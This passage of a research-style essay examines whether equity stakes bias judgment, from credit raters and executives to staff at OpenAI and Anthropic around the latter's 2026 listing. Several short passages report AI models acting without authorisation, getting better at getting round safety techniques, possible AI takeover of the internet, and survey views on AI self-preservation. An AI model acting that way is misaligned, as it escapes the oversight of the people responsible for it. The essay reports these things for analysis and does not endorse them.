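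Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. An employer can value good judgment and still discourage the employees who most often report bad news.

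#### Stock analysts whose bank sold the shares

Investment banks help companies list on the stock market, and they also employ analysts who advise investors which shares to buy. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) studied companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. Soon after the listings, analysts at the banks that had managed them issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares these banks' analysts recommended performed worse than those other analysts recommended, both before and after the recommendation.

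A company may choose a bank whose analysts sincerely think highly of it, so the analysts could have been too optimistic before the bank received any fee. Michaely and Womack also found that the same banks gave better advice about companies whose shares they had not sold, which makes a general lack of skill an unlikely explanation. Investors discounted the conflicted advice, but not enough.

Job prospects appear to influence stock analysts too. A study of earnings forecasts, republished by Hedge Fund Alpha, found that analysts whose forecasts favoured potential future employers had better careers, while bias towards other companies brought no such benefit.

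### When reputation restrained the raters

Rating agencies usually answer these criticisms by saying that their business depends on their reputation. If investors stopped trusting an agency, its ratings would be worthless to issuers, so it would be foolish to risk that trust for one fee. Some legal scholars have similarly argued that law firms should be allowed to sell shares to the public, because the share price would reflect the firm's reputation and give lawyers who owned shares a reason to protect it. By this logic, equity could make staff at an AI lab more careful.

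Reputation restrained the agencies to some extent. Moody's charged issuers for three decades before it went public, yet in the late 1990s it was still stricter than S&P. For ordinary company bonds, which have long default records and plenty of public information, the measured bias is mostly less than one notch. AAA ratings on CDO tranches were several notches too high, although part of that gap came from the agency's failure to apply its own default standard. Efing and Hau also found that agencies favoured important clients more on complicated deals and during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006. Defaults are rare in a boom, so an inflated rating is less likely to damage an agency's reputation soon.

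Regulation also weakened this discipline. Regulators let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so these firms could benefit from a high rating even if they doubted it. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that agencies had prospered by selling this regulatory advantage, whether or not their ratings were informative. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that the ratings of Moody's and S&P got worse as their competitor Fitch gained market share, perhaps because a good reputation is worth less when clients can easily leave.

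Public failure did not reliably make rating agencies more impartial. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that more than 11,000 downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities that had been rated AAA. Moody's and S&P later reached large settlements with the US government and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies remained just as reluctant to make downgrades that were expensive for their clients, and that this favouritism was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The banks that originated the loans charged more when a rating was likely to be biased, but the less informed investors who bought the loans later did not adjust for the bias as much.

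European results are more encouraging. In a working paper, Downing and colleagues (2024) examined 12,469 tranches issued between 1998 and 2018 and found that agencies seem to have stopped favouring issuers of structured products after the European Union tightened its rules. Investors were probably also more cautious after the crisis, so the rules may not fully explain the change.

Reputation therefore works best when mistakes are discovered quickly and customers can punish them. Reputation could restrain an AI lab's claims about how well its model writes code much more than it could restrain the lab's estimates of catastrophic risk.

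## Stock pay, product safety and silence in ordinary companies

Executives and employees who own part of their company resemble staff at a frontier lab more closely than drug advisers and credit raters do, because they judge their own company's products and accounts rather than products that other people make. Researchers can compare what these insiders owned with public records of recalls, corrected accounts and lawsuits, though such records show how people acted and only rarely what they believed.

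### Options and product recalls

A chief executive depends on one company for her income, reputation and much of her wealth, so she may take fewer risks than its shareholders would like. Boards grant stock options partly to make her bolder. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame investigated whether these options also make products less safe. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports that they followed 386 chief executives of listed companies regulated by the FDA from 2004 to 2011. They calculated how much of each executive's pay came from options over two years, then counted the company's recalls in the following year.

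*Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015) reports that companies that paid more in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls. The study covered makers of food, drinks, personal care products, medicines and medical devices, and counted only recalls of products that could injure, sicken or kill people. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in David Chandler and Bill Werther's *Strategic CSR* newsletter (2016), reported that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. If that is a relative increase, a company with a 20% chance of a recall would then have a 27% chance.

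Boards did not grant options at random. A company launching many new products may pay its chief executive in options, and new products probably fail more often than old ones. A recall also depends on a company's decision to admit a defect, so a company that hides defects can look safer in this data than one that reports them.

Stock options made little difference to chief executives who had founded their company or run it for at least ten years. Morgenson suggests that such people usually own many shares and feel that their own reputation depends on the company's. This is mildly reassuring about the founders of AI labs, but the finding concerns mistakes that hurt the company as well as its customers, so it does not show that founders take equal care over harms the company would never have to pay for.

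The study did not examine restricted stock, which Adam Wowak thought might lead to more balanced decisions because its owner loses money when the price falls. Since most of Anthropic's staff options behave like ordinary shares, the recall finding provides little evidence about the people who hold them.

### Executive equity and false accounts

Company accounts depend on many estimates. If a company sells machines on credit, it has to estimate how many buyers will pay, and an optimistic estimate raises this year's profit. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet appeared as cash. Executives who own shares make these estimates about their own company, much as lab staff estimate the risks of their own models.

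*CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006) found that companies had larger accruals when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. The paper measured this dependence by dividing the chief executive's gain from a 1% rise in the share price by the sum of that gain, salary and bonus. Among companies with assets below $1 billion, this ratio was 34.5% at the 75th percentile and 8.3% at the 25th. After allowing for the company's size, age, industry and other features, this difference corresponded to extra accruals worth 2% of assets, compared with average accruals of 8.9% of assets. The link was about a fifth as strong in larger companies.

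By the same formula, an Anthropic employee with the mean award and $500,000 a year in salary and bonus would have had a ratio of about 47% at the offer price. With $10 million in awards, the rough upper estimate of the median, the ratio would have been about 17%. An ordinary employee of an AI lab can therefore be as exposed to the share price as the chief executives in this research.

Large accruals can be legitimate. Xerox is a clearer case, because it had to cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2001 by $1.4 billion under a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). During that period its chief executive exercised options worth more than $20 million.

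Studies of proven or alleged misconduct had a different result. *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) compared companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with two groups it had not accused, and found no consistent link between executives' equity and the alleged fraud. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) counted ten earlier studies. Eight had found some link, but they disagreed about which kinds of equity mattered.

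Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker formed 4,559 pairs of chief executives with similar companies and circumstances but different equity incentives. Those with stronger incentives had no more restatements (corrections of past accounts), shareholder lawsuits or SEC actions, and if anything slightly fewer. The data ran from 2001 to 2005, when the United States tightened its rules after the Enron scandal, so executives may have been more careful than in the 1990s. Equity could also have made some of them more honest, because they would share the losses that false accounts eventually cause.

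#### A higher price or a more volatile one

False accounts raise the share price until someone discovers them, and then the price usually falls sharply. By one estimate, SEC enforcement leads to an average loss of 38% of market value. An executive who owns shares gains from the rise but has more to lose from the fall. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) therefore separates two features of executives' holdings. Delta is how much an executive's holdings gain in value when the share price rises by 1%, and vega is how much they gain when the share price becomes slightly more volatile.

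Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and the company can follow one of two plans. Under the calm plan, the share price is equally likely to be $18 or $22 next year. Under the risky plan, it is equally likely to be $10 or $30. The average is $20 under both plans. One executive has 100,000 options with a strike price of $2, and another has 200,000 with a strike price of $20.

| | 100,000 options at $2 | 200,000 options at $20 |
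| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payout under the calm plan | $1.8 million | $200,000 |
| Average payout under the risky plan | $1.8 million | $1 million |
| Average gain if all these prices were $1 higher | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Both executives have the same reason to want a higher share price. Only the one with the $20 options gains on average from the risky plan, because her options cannot be worth less than zero. The other could end up with $800,000 instead of at least $1.6 million, so if she dislikes risk she will prefer the calm plan.

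Armstrong and Larcker's team tested this on 2,446 companies between 1992 and 2009. Moving from the lowest tenth of companies by vega to the highest raised the chance of a restatement linked to fraud or misreporting by 3 percentage points, equal to the average chance. Delta generally had no clear effect once they allowed for vega. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) had similarly found that chief executives manipulated earnings more when they owned fewer shares and had more options with strike prices above the current price.

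The 2013 study also found more misreporting where executives' options had already gained a lot of value, even after allowing for vega. Many early employees of AI labs hold options like these. Their very low strike prices give the options little vega, which would be fairly reassuring without this finding.

Michael Mayberry, Hyun Jong Park and Tian Xu, writing for Duke University (2020), later reproduced the vega result, but the link disappeared when they allowed for each company's growth opportunities and how hard its managers were to monitor. They also studied the effects of an accounting rule that made companies count options as an expense, which led many to grant fewer. Again, they found no link between these incentives and manipulated earnings. Executives who like risk may simply choose companies that pay in options. Mayberry and colleagues do not rule out every link between stock pay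 and false accounts, but the research gives no firm basis for predicting that equity makes insiders report less honestly.

Executives also have to decide how serious an error is. In the United States, a company that finds a material error in past accounts has to announce it prominently, but can correct a smaller one more quietly. *Does Holding Stock Make Executives Prone to Accounting Errors?* (Romanek, 2016) quotes a report on research by Brian Hogan and Gregory Jonas, who found that executives with a high proportion of stock pay were more likely to play down material errors. An AI lab makes a similar decision when it chooses whether to put a worrying test result in the summary of a safety report or deep in an appendix. Hogan and Jonas's finding is also a correlation, so it could reflect the kinds of companies that pay in stock.

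### Options for ordinary staff and the reporting of misconduct

Junior employees may notice that something is wrong with their company's accounts, even though they do not sign them. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether stock options discourage them from reporting it. Their sample was 663 companies sued by shareholders over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They compared these with every other company in a large database of executive pay, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

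During the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted their ordinary staff more options than the comparison companies did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Fortune (2017) put the increase at 14%. Their grants in that period averaged 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at the comparison companies. Posner (2016) reports that the accused companies that granted more of these options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

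Call and colleagues interpret the extra options as consistent with managers trying to discourage whistleblowing. But options could discourage it even if nobody intends them to. Suppose a company's reported profits are growing quickly because its accounts are false. The board, unaware of this, grants options to keep staff from leaving. A bookkeeper receives 10,000 options at a strike price of $20, and the shares rise to $30, giving her a paper gain of $100,000. She then sees invoices that look wrong. If she reports them and the share price falls by 38%, to $18.60, her options will have no immediate value.

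The bookkeeper's colleagues would lose money too, and some of them are her friends. The invoices might have an innocent explanation, so she decides to wait for better evidence. Nobody has asked her to keep quiet, and she may sincerely believe she is only being careful. OpenAI's former exit agreements made the threat to equity explicit, but the bookkeeper's options can affect her decision without any such clause.

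In *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies manipulated earnings more after increasing staff options. The companies did this more through business decisions, such as when to spend or sell, than through accounting estimates. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely. The researchers also discuss a reason to doubt that options influence ordinary staff at all, which is that one employee's daily work hardly changes the share price, so she has little to gain from acting differently. Reporting misconduct is an exception, since one person with good evidence can bring the price down.

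At Anthropic's offer price, a 38% fall in the share price would have reduced the value of the average employee's stock awards by about $17 million. But a warning that a model is dangerous would rarely amount to an accusation of fraud, and might move the price much less. US law offers financial rewards for reporting securities violations, but an employee who reports a public danger that involves no such violation cannot count on a reward.

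In a published reply to Call and colleagues, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Richard Sloan called their evidence "largely circumstantial" and said it did not rule out other explanations. Young, fast-growing companies tend to grant many options, and their shareholders may also be more likely to sue when growth stops. At companies where nobody blew the whistle, there may have been less for staff to see. The sample also leaves out companies where employees' silence kept shareholders from suing.

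Fear of dismissal can also keep people quiet. Rajgopal himself blamed it for employees' silence during the scandal at the bank Wells Fargo. Equity could encourage some employees to speak up early, because a fraud that keeps growing will eventually cost shareholders more. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument but also cites studies in which stock pay appeared to reduce whistleblowing.

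### Employees who invest in their own employer

Many American employees can choose how to invest their retirement savings, and some put a large part into their employer's shares. This is risky, because they could lose their job and their savings at the same time. In *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001), the economist Shlomo Benartzi found that employees put about 10% of their own contributions into company stock at companies whose shares had performed worst over the past ten years, and about 40% at companies whose shares had performed best. The shares did not do better afterwards at companies where employees had invested more, so the employees were probably not acting on inside knowledge. They seem to have assumed that past success would continue. Benartzi also cited survey evidence that only about 16% of employees thought their company's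 shares were riskier than the stock market as a whole, though a single company's shares nearly always are.

Loyalty also affects how much company stock employees hold. In *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice*, Cohen (2009) compared employees of single-business companies with employees of conglomerates, who can't buy shares in their own division alone. Those at single-business companies put 10 percentage points (75%) more of their savings into company stock. Cohen estimated that this loyalty cost them nearly 20% of their retirement income. Anthropic is a single-business company in this sense, while a Google DeepMind researcher can buy shares in Alphabet but not in DeepMind alone.

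In both studies, people probably bought the company's shares because they already thought well of it. The Anthropic staff who kept shares they could have sold may have done so for the same reason. But *Lack of diversification among employee stock owners* criticises much of the research on employer stock for inferring motives from transactions. Some employees may keep their shares because they never get round to selling them.

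Some evidence suggests that ownership can also change how people feel about a company. Columbia Business School describes an app that gave its users $5 or $10 of stock in companies such as McDonald's and Chevron. The users' weekly spending at those companies doubled, and surveys suggested that loyalty was the main reason. However, these users were customers with tiny holdings, and their increased spending does not show that they believed the companies were safe.

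A study of Google's staff comes closer to measuring beliefs. From 2005, Google ran internal betting markets on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz found that the bets were too optimistic about Google, especially on and just after days when its share price rose. Optimists may be more likely to join Google, but that cannot easily explain these daily changes. The staff may have felt richer, or good news about the company may have improved their mood whether or not they owned shares. New hires were among the more optimistic bettors, although they had usually owned Google shares for the shortest time. This suggests that they were already somewhat optimistic when they joined.

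## Direct evidence from AI developers

No study appears to isolate the effect of equity on AI staff's estimates of risk. The nearest work, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), covers papers on language technology and relies on evidence from medicine and nutrition to argue that conflicts of interest matter. Google's internal bets measured how optimistic its staff were about deadlines, but nobody seems to have published a similar measure of optimism about AI's dangers. The labs could compare their employees' holdings with those employees' risk estimates, but outsiders have only surveys that do not record anyone's shares, a few public episodes, and what the companies write and do.

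### Surveys of industry and academic researchers

If equity made developers less worried about AI, researchers in industry might rate the danger lower than academics do. The largest survey to ask for probabilities comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. It offered them $50 and did not mention risk in the invitation. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was at least 5% in both industry and academia.

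Researchers at University College London instead asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, with about the same share in industry and academia. Another 4.0% named the alignment and control of AI. These figures are compatible with the 5% median, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten may still worry more about misinformation this year. AI Impacts puts the response rate at only 4%, so the respondents may be unrepresentative.

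For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies (10%). Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | More worried group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
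| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | academics |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | academics |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | academics |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | industry |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | industry |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | industry |
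| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | no difference |

The first row fits the idea that money makes people discount danger, but the fourth and fifth rows fit the opposite. All the industry averages are multiples of one fourteenth, so that group probably had only 14 members. If the two groups held the same views, a sample this small would still show a gap of 0.30 points or more on the first statement about 40% of the time.

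The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that "industry" covers anyone who works on AI at a company. Many of these respondents probably own no shares in a frontier lab. Suppose a tenth of industry respondents do, and their shares have lowered their average estimate of the risk from 10% to 5%. The average for industry as a whole would then fall by only half a percentage point, which none of these surveys could detect. The results do make it unlikely that researchers in industry generally dismiss the danger, but they provide almost no evidence about the few thousand people with millions of dollars at stake.

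### The letter backing Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned late on 21 November.

OpenAI's staff had a clear financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy up to $1 billion of stock from employees and other holders at an $86 billion valuation. The Information reported that the sale was back on track after Altman's return. If employees had sold all of that stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Microsoft had also offered to match their pay, which reduced how much they would lose by leaving, though it was less clear what would happen to the OpenAI units they already held.

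Other motives could also explain the letter. Many employees admired Altman, and the board had explained so little that even people who didn't care about the sale could have thought the board incompetent. Employees may also have feared that OpenAI would collapse and that they would lose their jobs and years of work. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman but signed the letter, saying that he regretted his part and wanted to reunite the company. His statement suggests that he feared a collapse, but as a co-founder he probably also had a large stake to lose.

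More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, so there is little difference in behaviour to explain. OpenAI had grown quickly, and many of the signers had probably joined too recently to sell anything in the tender, which weakens the simplest version of the financial explanation. But they did own units that would vest later, and colleagues could see who had not signed. A researcher who knew everyone's holdings could check whether the 70 or so who did not sign had less money at stake, but OpenAI has not released the holdings data.

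The letter is also a poor measure of anyone's view of AI risk. The directors had not said they dismissed Altman over a dangerous model, and an employee could have thought AI very dangerous and still preferred him to the board. The episode shows that staff with a shared financial interest can act together to overrule the body meant to oversee them, but it is unclear whether they did so because of that interest.

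### OpenAI's exit agreements

Six months later, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had kept many former employees quiet with an exit agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, which most companies treat as the employee's own property. OpenAI's documents also gave it broad power to exclude former staff from tender offers, which could leave them holding equity they couldn't sell.

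Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published documents he had signed that gave the company the power to cancel it. His signature on a long legal document does not prove that he had noticed the clause. In late May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

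Whatever its purpose, the threat meant that an employee who left because a model worried her had to choose between saying so and keeping what might be most of her savings. Part of this may have an innocent explanation. Companies often ask departing staff to promise not to disparage them, usually in exchange for severance pay, and OpenAI had trade secrets to protect. Its lawyers may have wanted to avoid bad publicity in general without thinking about warnings of catastrophe.

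The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is not evidence that they thought its models were safe, because many of them still had money at stake and were contractually barred from speaking freely. These constraints also weaken one of the few available tests, comparing how people talk about risk before and after they leave a lab.

In early June 2024, soon after OpenAI released former employees from the agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking labs not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk. Six signed anonymously. The timing suggests that the agreements had suppressed some criticism, but press coverage of the scandal and the recent departure of OpenAI's top safety researchers had also given people new reasons to speak.

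Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose his equity, which the New York Times put at about $1.7 million and which he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He eventually kept it, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. His conviction that OpenAI was not acting responsibly evidently mattered more to him than the money.

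Kokotajlo's refusal does not show how most people responded to the agreements. The public heard about him because he refused, while the people who signed were not allowed to mention the agreement, so we would expect to hear mainly about refusals even if they were rare. His case is good evidence that equity does not silence everyone, but the agreements suggest that OpenAI's lawyers expected it to silence most people.

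### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt locked in a race.

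He left after four months and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any stock vests. The company was preparing to go public at the time. If his grant vested evenly over four years, two more months of work would have brought him an eighth of it. The size of his grant is not public, but an eighth of an $8 million grant, for example, would be $1 million.

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes critics who think that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products look powerful and raise their valuations. Coxon's timing addresses this common suspicion because, as he pointed out, he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

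He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could benefit from damaging the reputation of Anthropic, its competitor. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and on the day of Anthropic's listing he joined a protest in favour of a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself. Such a ban would probably lower the value of his OpenAI shares. The stake more plausibly made resigning easier, since he wasn't giving up everything he had earned in the industry. Mills notes that Google researchers who resigned over safety had worked there for years and presumably left with vested stock.

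After the resignation, two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic, and presumably still owned or expected its shares, publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority.

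If Marks is right, the people with the most equity tend to be the most worried, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of motivated reasoning predicts. But selection could explain this. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Early employees are now senior and rich. Someone who joined in 2021 believing the risk was 40% and now puts it at 20% would still be more worried than a recent hire who says 5%. Owning shares could have halved her estimate without anyone noticing. Marks was also giving his impression of his colleagues and had no figures.

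It is also unclear what a lab employee means by a risk estimate of 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, two people with the same beliefs could give very different numbers, which would make a modest effect of money hard to detect.

The warnings are better evidence about the link between belief and action. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify continuing, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Both accounts describe people who believe in the danger and continue anyway. If money influences these people, it is more likely to affect their reasons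 for continuing than their estimates of the risk. The argument that someone worse will build the technology if they don't is a serious one, but it also supports the conclusion that best serves shareholders' financial interests.

Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. That would be an effect on what they say, and the opposite of the hype that critics allege. A financial interest could plausibly produce either alarm or reassurance, since alarm may convince investors that a product is powerful and reassurance may keep regulators away. To test the theory, critics would therefore have to specify in advance which one they expect, and from whom.

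Many others at the labs have expressed concern while risking less. In July 2026, more than 1,300 lab employees, some of them senior researchers, signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development carried out by AI itself, Nolan reports. Signing put no vested stock at risk, and a slowdown that applied to every lab would not have given competitors an advantage. Still, the letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that equity has persuaded lab staff in general that there is nothing to worry about.

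### Anthropic's prospectus and its leaders' essays

Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors a few weeks after Coxon left. Its prospectus contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

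In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says the filing still amounts to "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objects that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission and sound as normal as possible.

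These readings differ mainly in what they compare the prospectus with. It is extraordinarily alarming for a stock market filing, but rather mild next to what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while the passages journalists quoted from the filing give no probability. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports his September 2026 warning that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. The risk factors she quotes give no such timeline. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called it deeply unclear whether humanity's institutions are mature enough to handle the power AI will bring, whereas in the filing Anthropic tends to say that a bad outcome "could adversely affect our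 business".

That last phrase is there because US rules require a company to describe the main things that could make its shares a bad investment. A catastrophe belongs in the risk factors because it would hurt shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus that covers the risks to everyone else.

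#### How securities law affects the wording

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. They usually don't have to prove intent to deceive. This gives the company a strong reason to mention every serious danger, since investors can hardly complain about a loss it warned them of, and warning too much carries almost no legal risk. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that Anthropic's talk of catastrophe used to carry little risk and help its brand, whereas the company is legally liable for what it says in its risk factors.

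But the same liability discourages precision. If Anthropic had printed a figure of 25%, investors' lawyers could have asked what evidence supported it and why other executives disagreed. A law that protects companies' forecasts from some lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings. Similarly, if the company pledged to stop training whenever a certain test failed and then carried on, shareholders could argue that it had misled them. Lawyers therefore prefer words like "could" and "may", and avoid firm commitments about safety.

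A company also has a commercial reason to word its warnings mildly, because a prospectus is meant to sell shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), so the warnings evidently did not deter many buyers.

Neither the length nor the tone of the risk section reliably shows what Anthropic's executives believe, because liability favours more warnings and vaguer ones. The document would probably look much the same if none of them owned shares, since the company could be sued either way. A change in what Amodei says in his own essays would be more informative. On the day of the listing, he said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure and would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will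 put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). OpenAI's prospectus, once public, will allow the same comparison with Altman's statements.

### The delay after the listing

Outsiders can compare these words with a decision Anthropic announced on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

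A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The delay shows that it was willing to slow down at least a little on its own. This fits his other complaint, that the company, when selling shares, had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The delay's cost to the people who chose it can be roughly estimated by assuming that it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and that investors discount later profits by 10% a year. The shares would then lose about 1.2% of their value. At the price before the announcement, the average employee's awards would lose roughly $560,000 and each founder's stake more than $200 million. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime, and smaller if better security prevented an expensive accident.

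No such loss is visible in the share price, which rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That gain was worth about $7.7 million to the average employee. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because Anthropic's shares had been moving by several per cent a day and the effects of other news would hide an effect of about 1%. Detecting it would require comparing the price just before and just after the announcement and allowing for movements in other AI shares. Investors may also have already expected some of the delay, because the prospectus had mentioned an earlier delay for security work.

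Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School had told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that were bad for profits, and that investors would then pressure the company. This first case neither confirms nor refutes his prediction, because the decision may not have been bad for profits. A delay can free computing power for paying customers, and businesses that buy from Anthropic partly because it seems careful may find the announcement reassuring. Executives who cared only about the share price might therefore have made the same choice.

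The founders' special share also lets them outvote outside investors on most matters, a freedom that the heads of most listed companies lack. Their restraint is therefore evidence about them, but a weak guide to how a lab with ordinary shareholders would behave. The timing of the announcement is ambiguous too. By 30 November Anthropic already had the money from the offering, so the announcement could no longer reduce what it raised, but most staff still held at least 90% of their shares and would have lost money if the price fell.

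The six-week delay may have very little practical effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than a tenth of its length. This is plausible if research continues on smaller models and other labs keep training larger ones. However, Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is a critic of the industry, and the estimate depends on a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check.

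OpenAI's conduct is open to the same doubts. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated models that had acted without authorisation, but OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Short pauses after an embarrassing incident could reflect sincere concern or ordinary damage control. A delay would be stronger evidence of sincere concern if it let a competitor release first and the company maintained it while its share price fell.

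## Whether great wealth or a sense of mission limits the effect

AI developers may be better protected from the influence of money than drug advisers or credit raters because they are so rich. Someone with $40 million can already buy a house and stop working, so another $40 million would change her life very little. If she thinks a model is dangerous, she can say so, lose her job and still live comfortably, while a colleague with a mortgage and no savings has much more to fear. On this view, a stake stops mattering once it passes a certain size, so the enormous holdings at frontier labs are less worrying than they look.

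A sense of mission might also limit the effect, because a person whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe gains nothing by fooling herself about how likely it is. Many early employees joined before anyone could expect the shares to be worth much, because they thought AI would transform the world or might destroy it. Some people, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, have since acted against their own financial interest.

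### What a fall in the share price costs a rich person

Economists describe the declining value of money with a utility function, which measures how much good a person's wealth does her. A common choice is the natural logarithm, ln(w), where w is her wealth. An extra dollar is then worth 1/w, so it matters 44 times as much to someone with $1 million as to someone with $44 million, close to the mean award at Anthropic's offer price. The argument from wealth is therefore right about fixed sums, such as a $10,000 bonus, which should hardly interest the richer person.

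However, a fall in the share price takes away a proportion of a holding. Suppose both people have all their wealth in shares and the price halves. The richer person loses ln(44) − ln(22) = ln 2, or about 0.69, in utility. The other loses ln(1) − ln(0.5), which is the same amount. The losses are equal because the richer person loses 44 times as many dollars, but each matters a forty-fourth as much to her.

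Selling shares reduces the loss. If she has turned $20 million of her $44 million into cash and the share price halves, she has $32 million left and her loss is ln(44/32), or 0.32. The table ignores tax and includes two cases modelled on Anthropic's staff and founders.

| Wealth | Part held in shares | Wealth after the price halves | Loss of utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
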